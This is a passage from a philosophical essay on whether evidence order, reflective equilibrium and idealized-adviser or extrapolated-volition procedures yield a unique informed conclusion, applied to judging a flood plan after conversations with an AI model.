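Wagner (2011) argues in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* that this assumption is false in the jellybean case and that the observer should apply the rule to a different set of possibilities. For example, she could use the four combinations of bean colour and lighting. Suppose red lamps start with a probability of 1% and make any bean look red, while in ordinary light a red appearance is 81 times as probable if the bean is red. The glance then raises the probability of a red bean from 10% to 83% and of red lamps from 1% to 8%. If she then learns that the lamps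 are red, the probability of a red bean returns to 10%. If she learns about the lamps first, the glance leaves that probability at 10%. The order makes no difference, and her background beliefs affect what she concludes.

I think this settles the example, but a thorough holist will say there are always more reasons for doubt. The observer may be colour-blind, or may misjudge how things look to her. Weisberg argues that if the set of possibilities has to be fine enough to include every such doubt, the choice of inputs determines the new beliefs and the rule adds almost nothing. Gallow responds with a new rule, while Lange (2024) defends the old one in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*. For the informed-conclusion test, order makes no difference only if we can say in advance how each experience bears on every relevant possibility, including the possibility that the experience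 is misleading.

### When order should matter

Weisberg uses a traffic light to show that the order of experiences can properly affect a conclusion. A driver can expect to go through if the light looks red and then green, but should brake if it looks green and then red. The light changed between the two observations, so each order corresponds to different facts.

A speaker's choice of order can also be informative. If an evaluator knows that a consultant always opens with his strongest argument, and he opens with the number of homes protected, she learns that he has less confidence in his cost figures. As with wording, this inference depends on how the speaker made the choice, and she would learn nothing from a random order.

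A speaker's choice of what to include matters in the same way. Kelly imagines a listener whose only source on a man called Leopold passes on everything unflattering and withholds the rest. The listener is reasonable to think badly of Leopold as long as she has no reason to suspect this. Once she finds out, she would be unreasonable not to revise her opinion.

None of these cases is a serious problem for the test. We can add the times of the events and the speaker's method of selection to the evidence, and the result of conditioning on this larger body of evidence still doesn't depend on the order. But evaluators in the test then need those facts too. An evaluator who has read every document about the flood plan but doesn't know how the model chose their order is not yet fully informed.

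### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

A person's existing beliefs also affect what she examines next. Kelly discusses a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed set of studies and moved further apart. Each side examined the studies it disliked more closely than the ones it liked, and according to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, whom Kelly quotes, their criticisms were largely appropriate.

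Lord and his colleagues suggested that it is fair to give more weight to studies that agree with a well-founded belief. Kelly objects that this is a milder form of dogmatism and would also make a person's conclusion depend on which studies she read first.

His objection works against discounting that runs in only one direction. Suppose each study is equally likely to be sound and report the truth, or to be worthless and report a random result. An evaluator with no initial opinion reads a study in favour of deterrence, and her probability that deterrence works rises to 75%. A second study finds the opposite, and because of her new belief she gives it only a one-in-three chance of being sound. But the second study should also lower her trust in the first, from one half to one third. She ends at 50%, as she would have in the other order. A prior belief can properly reduce the weight of new evidence,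 provided that the new evidence can also reduce the weight of the old.

Closer scrutiny is different because it turns up real flaws. Kelly points out that scientists also spend more effort on explaining anomalies than on finding alternative explanations for results their theory already predicts, and he doubts that this is unreasonable. He treats how long to spend examining a study as a practical question, which might depend on whether one has a plane to catch, but holds that how confident to be afterwards depends on the evidence one then has.

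Kelly reconciles selective scrutiny with commutativity by distinguishing narrow evidence, meaning data, from broad evidence, which includes everything a person is aware of that affects what she is justified in believing. If two people have read the same crime figures but only one has thought of another explanation for them, their broad evidence differs. The order in which someone acquires a given body of broad evidence makes no difference to what she should believe, but the order in which she meets the data can affect which body of broad evidence she ends up with. Kelly accepts that this is path dependence but does not think it makes the resulting belief unreasonable.

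This preserves the principle but makes it less useful for the informed-conclusion test. A developer can control which documents the evaluator reads, but not which flaws and explanations occur to her as she reads them. She may therefore receive the same narrow evidence on every path and still end up with different broad evidence.

Kelly does think that people who know about this tendency should be less confident in beliefs that have probably benefited from it. Suppose half of arguments like those about the flood plan contain a hidden flaw, and the evaluator finds a flaw 90% of the time when she is suspicious and 30% of the time when she is sympathetic. If she finds no flaw, the chance that the argument has one is 9% after a suspicious reading and 41% after a sympathetic one. An evaluator who heard A first, came to favor the plan and then found a flaw in B should remember that she has given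 A only a sympathetic reading.

The correction narrows the gap between the two paths but may not close it. On one path she knows of a flaw in B and suspects one in A, and on the other the reverse is true. To close the gap, she would have to go back and examine A and B equally hard, which an idealization procedure could require.

Predictable shifts in opinion are harder to defend. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst accepts that standard Bayesians can move further apart on the same evidence, but points out that predictable shifts break the rule that today's belief should equal the expected value of tomorrow's. He and his colleagues used the same rule to detect belief entrenchment in language models.

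### Whether shared evidence brings people together

With conditioning, the final belief doesn't depend on the order of the evidence, but it still depends on the starting point. Three facts with a combined likelihood ratio of 6 raise an evaluator's probability from 10% to 40%, from 50% to 86%, or from 90% to 98%. A defender of the test might hope that enough evidence would close these gaps.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem on this question in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Two people with initial probabilities *P* and *Q* watch the same endless sequence of observations, and both update by conditioning. Their probabilities after *n* observations are *P*<sub>*n*</sub> and *Q*<sub>*n*</sub>. The main condition is that *Q* gives probability zero to every event to which *P* does, so that nothing *Q* considers possible is ruled out by *P*.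 The theorem also needs a technical condition to ensure that the conditional probabilities behave properly. It follows that, with probability 1 according to *Q*,

sup<sub>*A*</sub> |*P*<sub>*n*</sub>(*A*) − *Q*<sub>*n*</sub>(*A*)| → 0

where *A* ranges over all events that the complete sequence of observations would settle. In words, the largest disagreement about any such event shrinks to nothing.

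For example, two engineers are predicting whether a floodgate will open at its next test. One starts as if she had already seen nine successes and one failure, and the other as if he had seen the reverse, so their first predictions are 90% and 10%. After *n* tests, their predictions differ by 8/(*n* + 10), whatever the results were. The gap is 40 percentage points after 10 tests, about 7 after 100 and less than 1 after 1,000.

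When the condition about zero probabilities fails, shared evidence may not bring people to agreement. If one engineer is certain that the gate opens exactly 70% of the time and the other is certain that it opens exactly 60% of the time, no run of tests will change either engineer's mind. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, which argues that people can polarize even with an endless stream of shared evidence, is therefore compatible with Blackwell and Dubins. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* goes further and argues that even a weak kind of merging typically fails, in a mathematical sense of "typically". It concludes that theories of learning need substantive restrictions on people's beliefs, preferably based on experiments.

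People whose opinions about the observations merge can still disagree about what the observations mean. The usual results on agreement assume that people know how probable each signal is under each hypothesis. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty about these probabilities can leave people with substantially different beliefs after infinitely many signals.

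An invented example shows how this can happen. Two evaluators read an endless stream of independent reports on the flood plan, each favourable or unfavourable. The first is 99% sure that a good plan gets 70% favourable reports and a bad one 30%. The second is 99% sure that the figures are 71% and 29%. Each spreads the remaining 1% of probability evenly over the whole percentages from 0 to 100, whether the plan is good or bad.

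Suppose 70% of the reports are favourable. The first evaluator considers this about 10,000 times more probable if the plan is good than if it is bad, so she becomes almost certain that it is good. The second had expected 71% or 29%. For her, 70% is an unexpected result that is equally probable whether the plan is good or bad, so she learns nothing about the plan and returns to her starting opinion. If both had been 99.999% sure of their figures, the first would have become even more certain and the second would still have learned nothing.

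The evaluators satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition, and they come to agree about the observations, since both now expect 70% of future reports to be favourable. But the stream of reports doesn't settle whether the plan is good, so the theorem doesn't require the evaluators to agree about that.

Small uncertainty doesn't always have such a large effect, and Acemoglu and colleagues also work out when it does. If the second evaluator in this example had allowed for rates close to 71%, they would have treated 70% as good news. The example still shows that agreement depends on more than the amount of evidence. An evaluator who trusts engineers and one who suspects them of overselling may read the same reports forever without agreeing on the plan.

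### Arguments and new hypotheses

The evaluator in the original example had only two arguments to consider. We can't use a theorem about infinitely many observations to work out how close two people's beliefs will be after two arguments, or two hundred, and nobody can produce endless new arguments about one flood wall.

Arguments also differ from observations in a more basic way. In standard probability theory, every logical truth has a probability of 1, so an ideal Bayesian who accepts some premises has already accepted whatever follows from them and would learn nothing from a valid argument based on them. Real people learn a great deal from arguments. One can try to fit this into the theory by treating "argument B contains an equivocation" as a fact to be learned. The order of such facts would then make no difference, but only for someone who, before hearing any argument, had assigned probabilities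 to all the possible flaws and worked out what each would imply. A real evaluator forms many of these opinions while hearing the arguments.

A related difficulty is that new hypotheses can weaken the support for old ones. In Kelly's historical example, the fact that many organisms are well suited to their surroundings supported the idea of a divine designer more strongly before Darwin offered another explanation, though the biological facts hadn't changed. Conditioning can move probability between hypotheses already under consideration, but it doesn't determine how much to assign to a new one.

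Suppose the evaluator has two explanations for the town's flood records. She started at even odds, the records favour the first explanation by a factor of 6, and she now gives it 6/7, or 86%. Then she thinks of a third explanation that predicts the records exactly as well as the first. She could ask what probability she would have given it at the start. If she would have given each explanation one third, the first falls to 46%. If she would have given the third 10% and split the rest equally between the other two, the first falls only to 72%. She has to choose this starting probability after seeing the records and coming to favour the first explanation, so the order in which she thought of the explanations may affect her choice. More records won't separate the first explanation from the third if the two always make the same predictions.

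A defender can stipulate that the ideal evaluator has every hypothesis and argument in mind from the beginning. With a fixed list and fixed starting probabilities, the order of the evidence would make no difference. But someone has to supply the list and the probabilities that this particular person would have given to ideas she has never had, and the theorems don't help with either.

No series of observations settles how much a flooded farm should count against a flooded house, so two evaluators could agree on every prediction about the river and still rate a flood plan differently. If further reflection would bring them to agree, it would have to work by some process other than conditioning on shared evidence, such as adjusting their principles to fit their judgments about particular cases, and vice versa.

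## Whether reflective equilibrium has a single endpoint

The usual name for this back-and-forth between principles and judgments is reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described it in 1955, using logic as his example. We change a rule of inference if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. As Freivogel reports in *Virtuously Circular* (2023), Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he thought that agreement between rules and inferences was all the justification either needed.

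John Rawls brought the method into ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Suppose the evaluator thinks it wrong to flood a farm without the owner's consent, but right to close a shop for a month while the wall goes up, even though the shopkeeper objects. She tries the principle that the town should never harm anyone without consent. It explains her judgment about the farm but conflicts with her judgment about the shop. She can narrow the principle to lasting harm, or decide that closing the shop is wrong. She is in reflective equilibrium when her principles and judgments fit together.

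Rawls wanted people to start from *considered judgments*, the judgments they make when they are well placed to judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the mainstream view, but some philosophers let people start from whatever opinions they have.

A person's judgments and principles can fit together and still be mistaken. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett imagined a gambler who bets on numbers that haven't come up for a while and accepts the principle that such numbers are due. Norman Daniels answered such cases with *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which judgments and principles also have to fit a person's background theories. Probability theory would conflict with the gambler's principle, so his path would not be admissible. Ethics, however, has fewer background theories that everyone accepts.

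### One person from one start, or many people from many

Rawls asked whether reflective equilibrium leads to a unique result but declined to speculate. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath split the question in two in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). *Intrapersonal convergence* means that a person can reach only one equilibrium from a given starting point. *Interpersonal convergence* means that people with different starting points reach the same equilibrium. Interpersonal convergence requires intrapersonal convergence, because if one starting point could lead to two equilibria, two people who shared it could reach different ones.

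The informed-conclusion test concerns one person at a time, so it might seem to need only intrapersonal convergence, and each evaluator could have her own fully informed conclusion about the flood plan. But an evaluator who has talked to a model for a month has two possible starting points for reflection, her opinions before the conversation and her opinions after it.

Daniel Bonevac, in *Reflection without Equilibrium* (2004), and McPherson, in *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium*, doubt that even one person has a single equilibrium. In Freivogel's summary of their objection, the result can depend on the order in which she makes her adjustments, or on which of several permissible adjustments she makes. Bonevac draws on belief revision theory, the formal study of how to change a set of beliefs. Suppose the evaluator believes that the flood plan is acceptable, that it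 floods land without consent, and that no acceptable plan does so. She could restore consistency by giving up any one of these beliefs, so the need for consistency doesn't determine which one she should give up.

The order of adjustments can then determine which principle she adopts. Suppose two of her judgments support the principle of protecting the most homes and two others support the principle of never flooding land without consent. If she starts with the first pair, she may adopt the first principle and revise the other two judgments to fit it. If she starts with the second pair, she may do the reverse, and either order follows Goodman's instructions.

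McPherson concludes, on formal and empirical grounds, that nothing "even minimally determinate" counts as a person's psychology in wide reflective equilibrium. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that the order of trolley cases affects philosophers' judgments about them seems to be relevant evidence, although it covers only a single session. But McPherson's conclusion is much stronger than the claim that a person has more than one equilibrium, because those equilibria might agree on nearly everything.

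Kelly and McGrath grant, for the sake of argument, that each person reaches only one equilibrium, but object that different people will still reach different ones. If two people disagree but each has consistent judgments that a few principles explain well, the method gives neither much reason to change. Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that the method seemed to do little more than reshuffle a person's initial prejudices. Bayesians who start with different opinions can hope that many shared observations will bring their opinions closer, but reflection on principles has no obvious equivalent.

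For decades, both sides argued from informal descriptions of the method that left it unclear which adjustments it allows.

### A model that compares every option

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a calculation. They represent a topic as a fixed list of *n* sentences and their negations, together with the valid arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. They may conflict with each other, as long as she doesn't accept both a sentence and its negation. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model scores a combination of commitments and theory by

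*Z* = *α*<sub>*A*</sub>*A* + *α*<sub>*S*</sub>*S* + *α*<sub>*F*</sub>*F*

where the three weights add up to 1. *A*, *S* and *F* each have the form 1 − *x*², with a different *x* for each:

- *Account* (*A*) measures how well the theory fits the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to a penalty, and each consequence of the theory that the person hasn't accepted adds 0.3. Dividing the penalty by *n* gives *x*.
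- *Systematicity* (*S*) rewards theories that explain a lot with few principles. Here *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies.
- *Faithfulness* (*F*) measures how much of her original view the person keeps. Here *x* is the number of initial commitments that she has dropped or reversed, divided by *n*.

She first chooses the theory that scores highest with her current commitments, then the commitments that score highest with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always stops, because every change raises the score and the number of combinations of theory and commitments is finite. A *full equilibrium* is a combination that has the highest possible score for her starting point and whose theory implies all her commitments and nothing else.

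Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences:

1. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley and save five.
4. One must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

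Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and contradicts sentence 2. A person starts out accepting sentences 1, 2 and 3. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The table shows the formulas' results for some of her options.

| Step | Option | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a theory | Sentence 4 alone | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
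| | Sentences 1, 2 and 3 as separate principles | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Revise commitments, accepting 4 | Keep 2 | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 |
| | Have no opinion on 2 | 0.994 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.991 |
| | Reject 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

She adopts sentence 4 as her theory because that one principle covers most of what she believes. She then gives up her view that the bystander may use the switch, which brings her to a full equilibrium.

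This result depends on the weights. If systematicity counts for only 0.05 and faithfulness for 0.40, the same calculation leads her to keep all three judgments as separate principles and reject sentence 4. That combination scores 0.988, compared with 0.975 for the previous endpoint. Her starting point and arguments are the same, but she now cares less about a simple theory. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method should fix the weights, let them vary with the topic, or let each person choose her own. If people can choose, this example has at least two admissible endpoints.

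Even with fixed weights, two options can tie. In another example from Beisbart and colleagues, a person starts with five judgments. One principle implies the first three and contradicts the fourth, while another implies the last three and contradicts the second. The two principles are incompatible and fit her judgments equally well, so the model picks one at random at the first step. She can reach a full equilibrium either by accepting the first principle and rejecting her fourth judgment or by accepting the second principle and rejecting her second judgment.

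### How often the model has one endpoint

Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave each set two random starting positions, for a total of 26,000 setups. When options tied, he followed every branch. Of the 26,000 setups, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these (77%) led to exactly one. For 2,444 sets of arguments, each starting position led to exactly one full equilibrium, but both led to the same one for only 648 of those sets (27%).

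In a second set of simulations, he tried all 2,186 possible starting positions for each of 30 sets of arguments. A median of 870 starting positions led to a full equilibrium, and these reached a median of just 22 different endpoints. Two people picking at random among 22 endpoints would agree only about 5% of the time, so 27% is probably a good deal better than chance.

Other weights gave broadly similar results, although the number of endpoints varied.

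| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | One start leads to one endpoint | Two starts lead to the same endpoint | Median number of endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 16 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 22 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 55 |

People agreed most often when systematicity had the most weight and least often when faithfulness did. Freivogel suggests that critics have underestimated systematicity, which pushes people toward a few simple theories with broad scope.

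The 77% figure leaves out the 12,379 setups that never led to a full equilibrium. Freivogel excludes them because a person who stops short of one could still improve her position, so where she stopped shouldn't count against the method. This makes sense if an endpoint gets its authority from its high score, but if the authority comes from following the rules, the excluded setups count too, because the people in them followed every rule. Beisbart and colleagues point out that philosophers have paid little attention to this choice.

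Reflection also brought different people's views closer together. The proportion of pairs whose commitments were compatible rose from 7% to 31%. However, Freivogel counts two positions as incompatible whenever either one contradicts itself, and many of the random starting positions did, so some of the increase comes from individuals becoming consistent rather than from two people's views converging. The average similarity between two people's commitments, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose more modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57.

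Critics have also charged that reflective equilibrium could justify anything, and in one sense the simulations support them. For all 30 sets of arguments, every sentence was part of some endpoint, and so was its negation. A persuader who could choose a person's starting commitments could therefore find some that led to whichever verdict the persuader wanted on any sentence. When the starting position was fixed, the endpoints included every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 cases. But a disagreement between endpoints about even one sentence is still a problem for the informed-conclusion test if that sentence is the one at issue.

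Ties are the only source of path dependence in these simulations. At each step, the person compares every possible theory or every possible set of commitments, so she never considers one case before another. The 77% therefore doesn't measure how often the order of cases or arguments would matter.

Nobody can reflect like this about a real moral problem. Freivogel mentions an application of the method to the precautionary principle that involved more than a hundred elements, and a hundred sentences allow about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> positions. He expects larger problems to produce more ties and so more endpoints. More finely graded scores might make exact ties rarer, but a person without numerical scores couldn't tell a tie from a very small difference, so she would still have to make some arbitrary choices.

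### Judging one case at a time

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) model people who encounter cases one by one and revise a rule as they go, which is closer to how philosophers work. Each case is a string of five yes-or-no features, which gives 32 possible cases. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the proportion of features in which another case may differ from the central one and still be acceptable. Excluding rules that accept everything or nothing, each of the 32 central cases can have four tolerances, so there are 128 possible equilibria. Two people who picked among them at random would agree less than 1% of the time.

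The person has intuitions that some cases are acceptable and others unacceptable. If she has no intuition about a case, or her intuition agrees with the rule, she applies the rule. If her intuition conflicts with the rule, she can move the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case. She no longer has an intuition about a postponed case when she returns to it, which ensures that she eventually finishes.

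A smaller example shows how order can matter. Suppose that flood plans have four features, and that the evaluator starts with YYYY as her central case and accepts plans that differ from it in at most one feature. This rule excludes plans A (YYNN) and B (NNYY), but her intuition is that both are acceptable. She considers these two plans first and has no other intuitions. The table shows her final verdicts under the rules of Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model.

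| How she resolves conflicts | A comes first | B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the central case | Accepts A, rejects B | Accepts B, rejects A |
| Changes the tolerance | Accepts both | Accepts both |
| Suppresses the intuition | Rejects both | Rejects both |
| Postpones the case | Rejects both | Rejects both |

If she moves the central case one step toward A, her rule covers A. She then has to reject B, because no central case is within one step of both plans and she isn't allowed to overturn a verdict she has already given. She can reach any of the four combinations of verdicts from the same starting rule and intuitions, depending on the order of the plans and how she handles conflicts.

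In their simulations, Baumgaertner and Lassiter compared communities of ten people who did not communicate. If everyone started with a different rule, they usually reached close to ten different equilibria. If everyone started with the same rule, they reached fewer, but they still diverged, and more so when they had more intuitions, because each intuition was another chance for a conflict. People who usually changed their tolerance converged more than people who usually moved the central case, although some ended up with rules that accepted no cases.

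The communities came close to agreement only when their members shared almost everything, including the starting rule, the order of cases, the way they tended to resolve conflicts, and a ranking of which features mattered most. Even then, small random differences in how people resolved conflicts were enough to make them diverge. Seeing the cases in different orders made them diverge more. If we think of the ten people as ten versions of one evaluator with the same starting point, the result is also evidence against intrapersonal convergence.

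Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tested whether people would converge if their intuitions followed a pattern. They made one feature necessary for a case to seem acceptable, as if there were something for the intuitions to track. This helped people converge when they had few intuitions, but it made no discernible difference once they had intuitions about more than roughly a tenth of the cases.

The model probably exaggerates the effect of order, because the people in it can't reconsider a verdict. Baumgaertner and Lassiter adopted this restriction to guarantee that each person reaches some equilibrium, and they argue that real people would not converge more easily than their idealized ones. But the restriction gives early cases a permanent influence, and Rawls and Goodman would both let a person revise earlier verdicts. In the example, an evaluator who could reconsider A after seeing B might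 notice that a wider tolerance would accommodate both intuitions, whichever plan came first.

The researchers later let people share their verdicts, which others could treat as precedents, as judges do. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, report that groups with more communication were more likely to settle on the same principle. That agreement doesn't make the endpoint canonical. If the first verdicts become precedents for everyone else, the same group might have agreed on a different principle had it started with different cases.

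### From toy models to real reflection

The examples with ties and with plans A and B show that a person can follow a precise version of the method without error and still have more than one possible endpoint. The percentages are much weaker evidence, because they depend on arguments and intuitions that a computer generated at random. Real moral views are not random, and most people share many judgments. In Freivogel's simulations, similar starting points tended to lead to similar endpoints, and an evaluator's views before and after a month of conversation would presumably have more in common than two random positions.

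The results also depend on modelling details that nobody has a firm basis for choosing. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four versions of the model by Beisbart and colleagues. They could draw no general conclusions about which version performs best, because the model's behaviour depended too much on details such as the weights and the number of sentences.

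Some of the simplifications in the model by Beisbart and colleagues probably make multiple endpoints too common. The model counts every commitment equally, but a real person is surer of some judgments than others, which could break many ties. Other simplifications have the opposite effect. The model gives people every relevant sentence and argument at the start, but a real evaluator might think of a new principle halfway through, and which one occurs to her may depend on the cases she has just considered.

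### The pluralist reply

Freivogel accepts that reflective equilibrium doesn't always have a unique result, but denies that this is a serious defect. On his pluralist view, several positions can be justified. We should describe each equilibrium relative to the person's starting commitments, the arguments available to her, and the weights she gives to account, systematicity and faithfulness. He thinks this is far from accepting any view, since hundreds of starting positions led to only about 22 endpoints. He also quotes the philosopher Michael DePaul, who expects wide reflective equilibrium to leave a small number of significantly different moral views.

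Kelly and McGrath, as quoted by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, describe how one might object to reflective equilibrium having more than one endpoint, on the grounds that a good method should bring rational people who follow it perfectly to agree over time. This objection seems right if there are moral facts for the method to discover, but pluralism is more plausible if moral truth depends on the outcome of reflection.

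Pluralists can also treat disagreement as a reason to keep reflecting. Freivogel suggests that people who find they have reached very different equilibria should doubt whether they have finished. Folke Tersman goes further and argues that a person shouldn't start from judgments that equally competent people dispute. Brun and colleagues point out, and Tersman acknowledges, that removing disputed judgments leaves less to constrain the choice of principles, so a person is more likely to have several equilibria. The flood-plan evaluator faces another difficulty, because she disagrees only with the person she would have been on another path, and she may never learn what that person would have concluded.

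Thomas Scanlon distinguishes a person's justification for accepting a principle from the justification of the principle itself. She can be justified in accepting it, because she has thought carefully and has no reason to give it up, even if the principle isn't justified. Reflective equilibrium may well provide the first kind of justification on every admissible path. If so, an evaluator who carefully reaches a rating of 7 would be justified in holding it, and would have been equally justified in holding a 4 if she had reached that instead. The pluralist reply is therefore a reasonable defence of the evaluator, but it gives a developer no reason to train a model to move her toward the 7 instead of the 4.

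## Idealized advisers and extrapolated values

Reflective equilibrium starts from the opinions a person already has. A developer looking for a reason to prefer the 7 to the 4 could instead ask what the evaluator would want if she knew everything relevant. Many philosophers define what is good for a person in a similar way. A woman may be desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, so getting what she wants would not benefit her. Sobel (2009) uses this case in *Subjectivism and Idealization* to introduce *full information accounts*, on which a person's good depends on what she would want if she understood her options. He lists Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among the philosophers who have developed or endorsed such an account.

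Norlin (1995), reviewing work by a critic of these accounts, calls the informed self an "Ideal Advisor". The adviser fully understands, both intellectually and imaginatively, the person's situation and the ways her life might go. On this account, one option is better for the person than another if, and because, her adviser would prefer it for her.

On this view, the adviser's preference is supposed to make the option better, not merely to show that it is better, so no further fact could settle a disagreement between two equally informed advisers.

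The same idea can apply to moral values. How an evaluator should weigh a flooded farm against a flooded house, by her own standards, would depend on how her informed self would weigh them. That informed self would presumably need to know what it is like to lose each one.

### Learning about lives in some order

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised similar doubts about what she called a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person could survey all her possible lives. The part of their case that concerns order can be set out in six steps:

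1. To judge which of two lives is better for someone, the adviser must know what each would be like for her.
2. Descriptions can't convey all of this, so the adviser has to live the lives, or imagine them so vividly that it comes to the same thing.
3. Nobody can live two lives at once, so the adviser must take them in some order.
4. Living a life leaves memories, tastes and standards of comparison, which change what the next life is like.
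5. Advisers who take the lives in different orders may therefore prefer different lives.
6. Being fully informed doesn't favour one order over another.

If all six are true, "what she would want if fully informed" may not pick out a single preference.

People often learn about other lives from novels, friends and visits, which could be a reason to reject step 2. But an adviser who relied on descriptions would still have to read them in some order.

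Step 6 has exceptions. Part of the experience of farming one valley all your life may be never having wanted to live anywhere else. An adviser who has just spent ten years in a city can't find out what that is like, so she would be better informed if she lived in the valley first. But if each of two lives depends on not having known the other, no order gives her an accurate experience of both.

Step 5 doesn't always follow from step 4. Suppose, with invented numbers, an adviser who came to each life fresh would rate life in the valley at 6 and life in the city at 8. The table shows two ways the first life might affect her rating of the second. In one, the contrast exaggerates the difference between the ratings by half. In the other, she grows attached to whichever life she experiences first and rates the second 3 points lower.

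| Effect of the first life | Valley first | City first |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Valley 6, city 9 | City 8, valley 5 |
| Attachment | Valley 6, city 5 | City 8, valley 3 |

With contrast, her ratings depend on the order, but she prefers the city by 3 points either way. She prefers whichever life she took first with attachment, but only because the attachment (3 points) is larger than the original difference (2 points). So the argument is most convincing when two lives are close in value, or when living one of them would change a person profoundly. Neither philosopher needs to show that this happens often, since one such pair is enough to leave an adviser's preferences undetermined.

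### Forgetting one life before the next

An obvious fix is to have the adviser forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel describes a more everyday version in his later paper, which defends the use of informed desires. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order, in case a trace of toothpaste affects the first taste.

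Cleansing the palate works because it removes the traces of flavour without changing the taster's preferences. But someone who forgot ten years in the city might still have the impatience she acquired there, so the repair has to restore her character as well as her memory. We could imagine doing this with a simulated person, or even having two identical copies live the two lives at the same time, which would avoid step 3.

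Somebody still has to compare the lives afterwards. If the adviser recovers her memories one life at a time, the order in which she recalls the lives could influence her just as the order in which she lived them did. If she recovers them all at once, she remembers the city when she looks back on the valley, and the farmer's contentment may now seem narrow to her. If she recovers no memories and reads reports from the two copies, she is relying on descriptions again, which step 2 ruled out.

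If the copies rated their lives instead, we wouldn't know whether the farmer's 8 meant the same thing as the city-dweller's 8. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard, who defends the view that the problem of comparing how well off different people are arises just as much within one person's life.

Forgetting would still remove contrast and fatigue, the effects that an idealization procedure has most reason to exclude, but it would not provide a neutral point of view for the final comparison. According to a passage from the 1994 paper that Murphy (1999) quotes, the limitations that full information removes play a fundamental role in shaping how we value things. An adviser without any of those limitations may have no settled way of valuing things, while an adviser who keeps some of them values things as a particular person does.

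### Spread in coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies idealization to everyone at once. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that cohere.

Yudkowsky did not assume that each person's extrapolation has a single result. He used *spread* for cases where an extrapolated volition becomes unpredictable or random, and *muddle* for cases where it contradicts itself. Agreement between people counts as coherent only if their volitions are largely free of spread and muddle on the matter in question. He wanted the AI to hold back because of an objection more readily than it acts on a shared wish.

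Suppose the AI extrapolates the flood-plan evaluator's volition 1,000 times, varying the order of the arguments, and she settles on a rating of 7 in 600 runs and 4 in 400. Her volition has a lot of spread, so it should contribute little to choosing between the two ratings. The AI could still rely on her rating being above 3, since that holds in every run.

Spread often accompanies a range of endpoints, but either can occur without the other. The AI may be unable to predict a person's conclusion simply because the calculation is too hard, even if every admissible path would lead her to the same conclusion. An AI that always presents the arguments in the same order may find no spread in somebody whose conclusion depends on the order. Random runs can also miss a rare endpoint. If 5% of paths lead to the 4, then 20 independent runs have a 36% chance of never reaching it.

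Treating spread as a reason for restraint is more cautious than choosing one answer, but it works best when restraint does little harm. If the AI declines to decide about the wall and nobody builds it, the houses flood. A developer training a model on ratings faces a similar difficulty, because excluding every judgment with a large spread also removes many of the contested moral questions that the standard was supposed to help with.

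The measured spread also depends on which extrapolations the AI considers. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people's values in the way those people would wish, but people may disagree, or be undecided, about how they want this done.

### Letting the person's attitudes choose the procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the name *idealizing subjectivism* for the view that something is valuable relative to a person because she would value it after some idealization procedure. The view was roughly his best guess about the nature of value, but he came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard.

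One of Carlsmith's reasons is that complete information might not be enough to determine what somebody values. Ordinary values depend on accidents. Someone might fall for a woman who loves the Stoics, move to another state with her, read Seneca, make new friends, and end up caring about things they would otherwise have ignored. Carlsmith suspects that ideal reflection could work in a similar way, and that the order in which a person encounters books and experiences could lead to very different values even if they eventually get through all of them.

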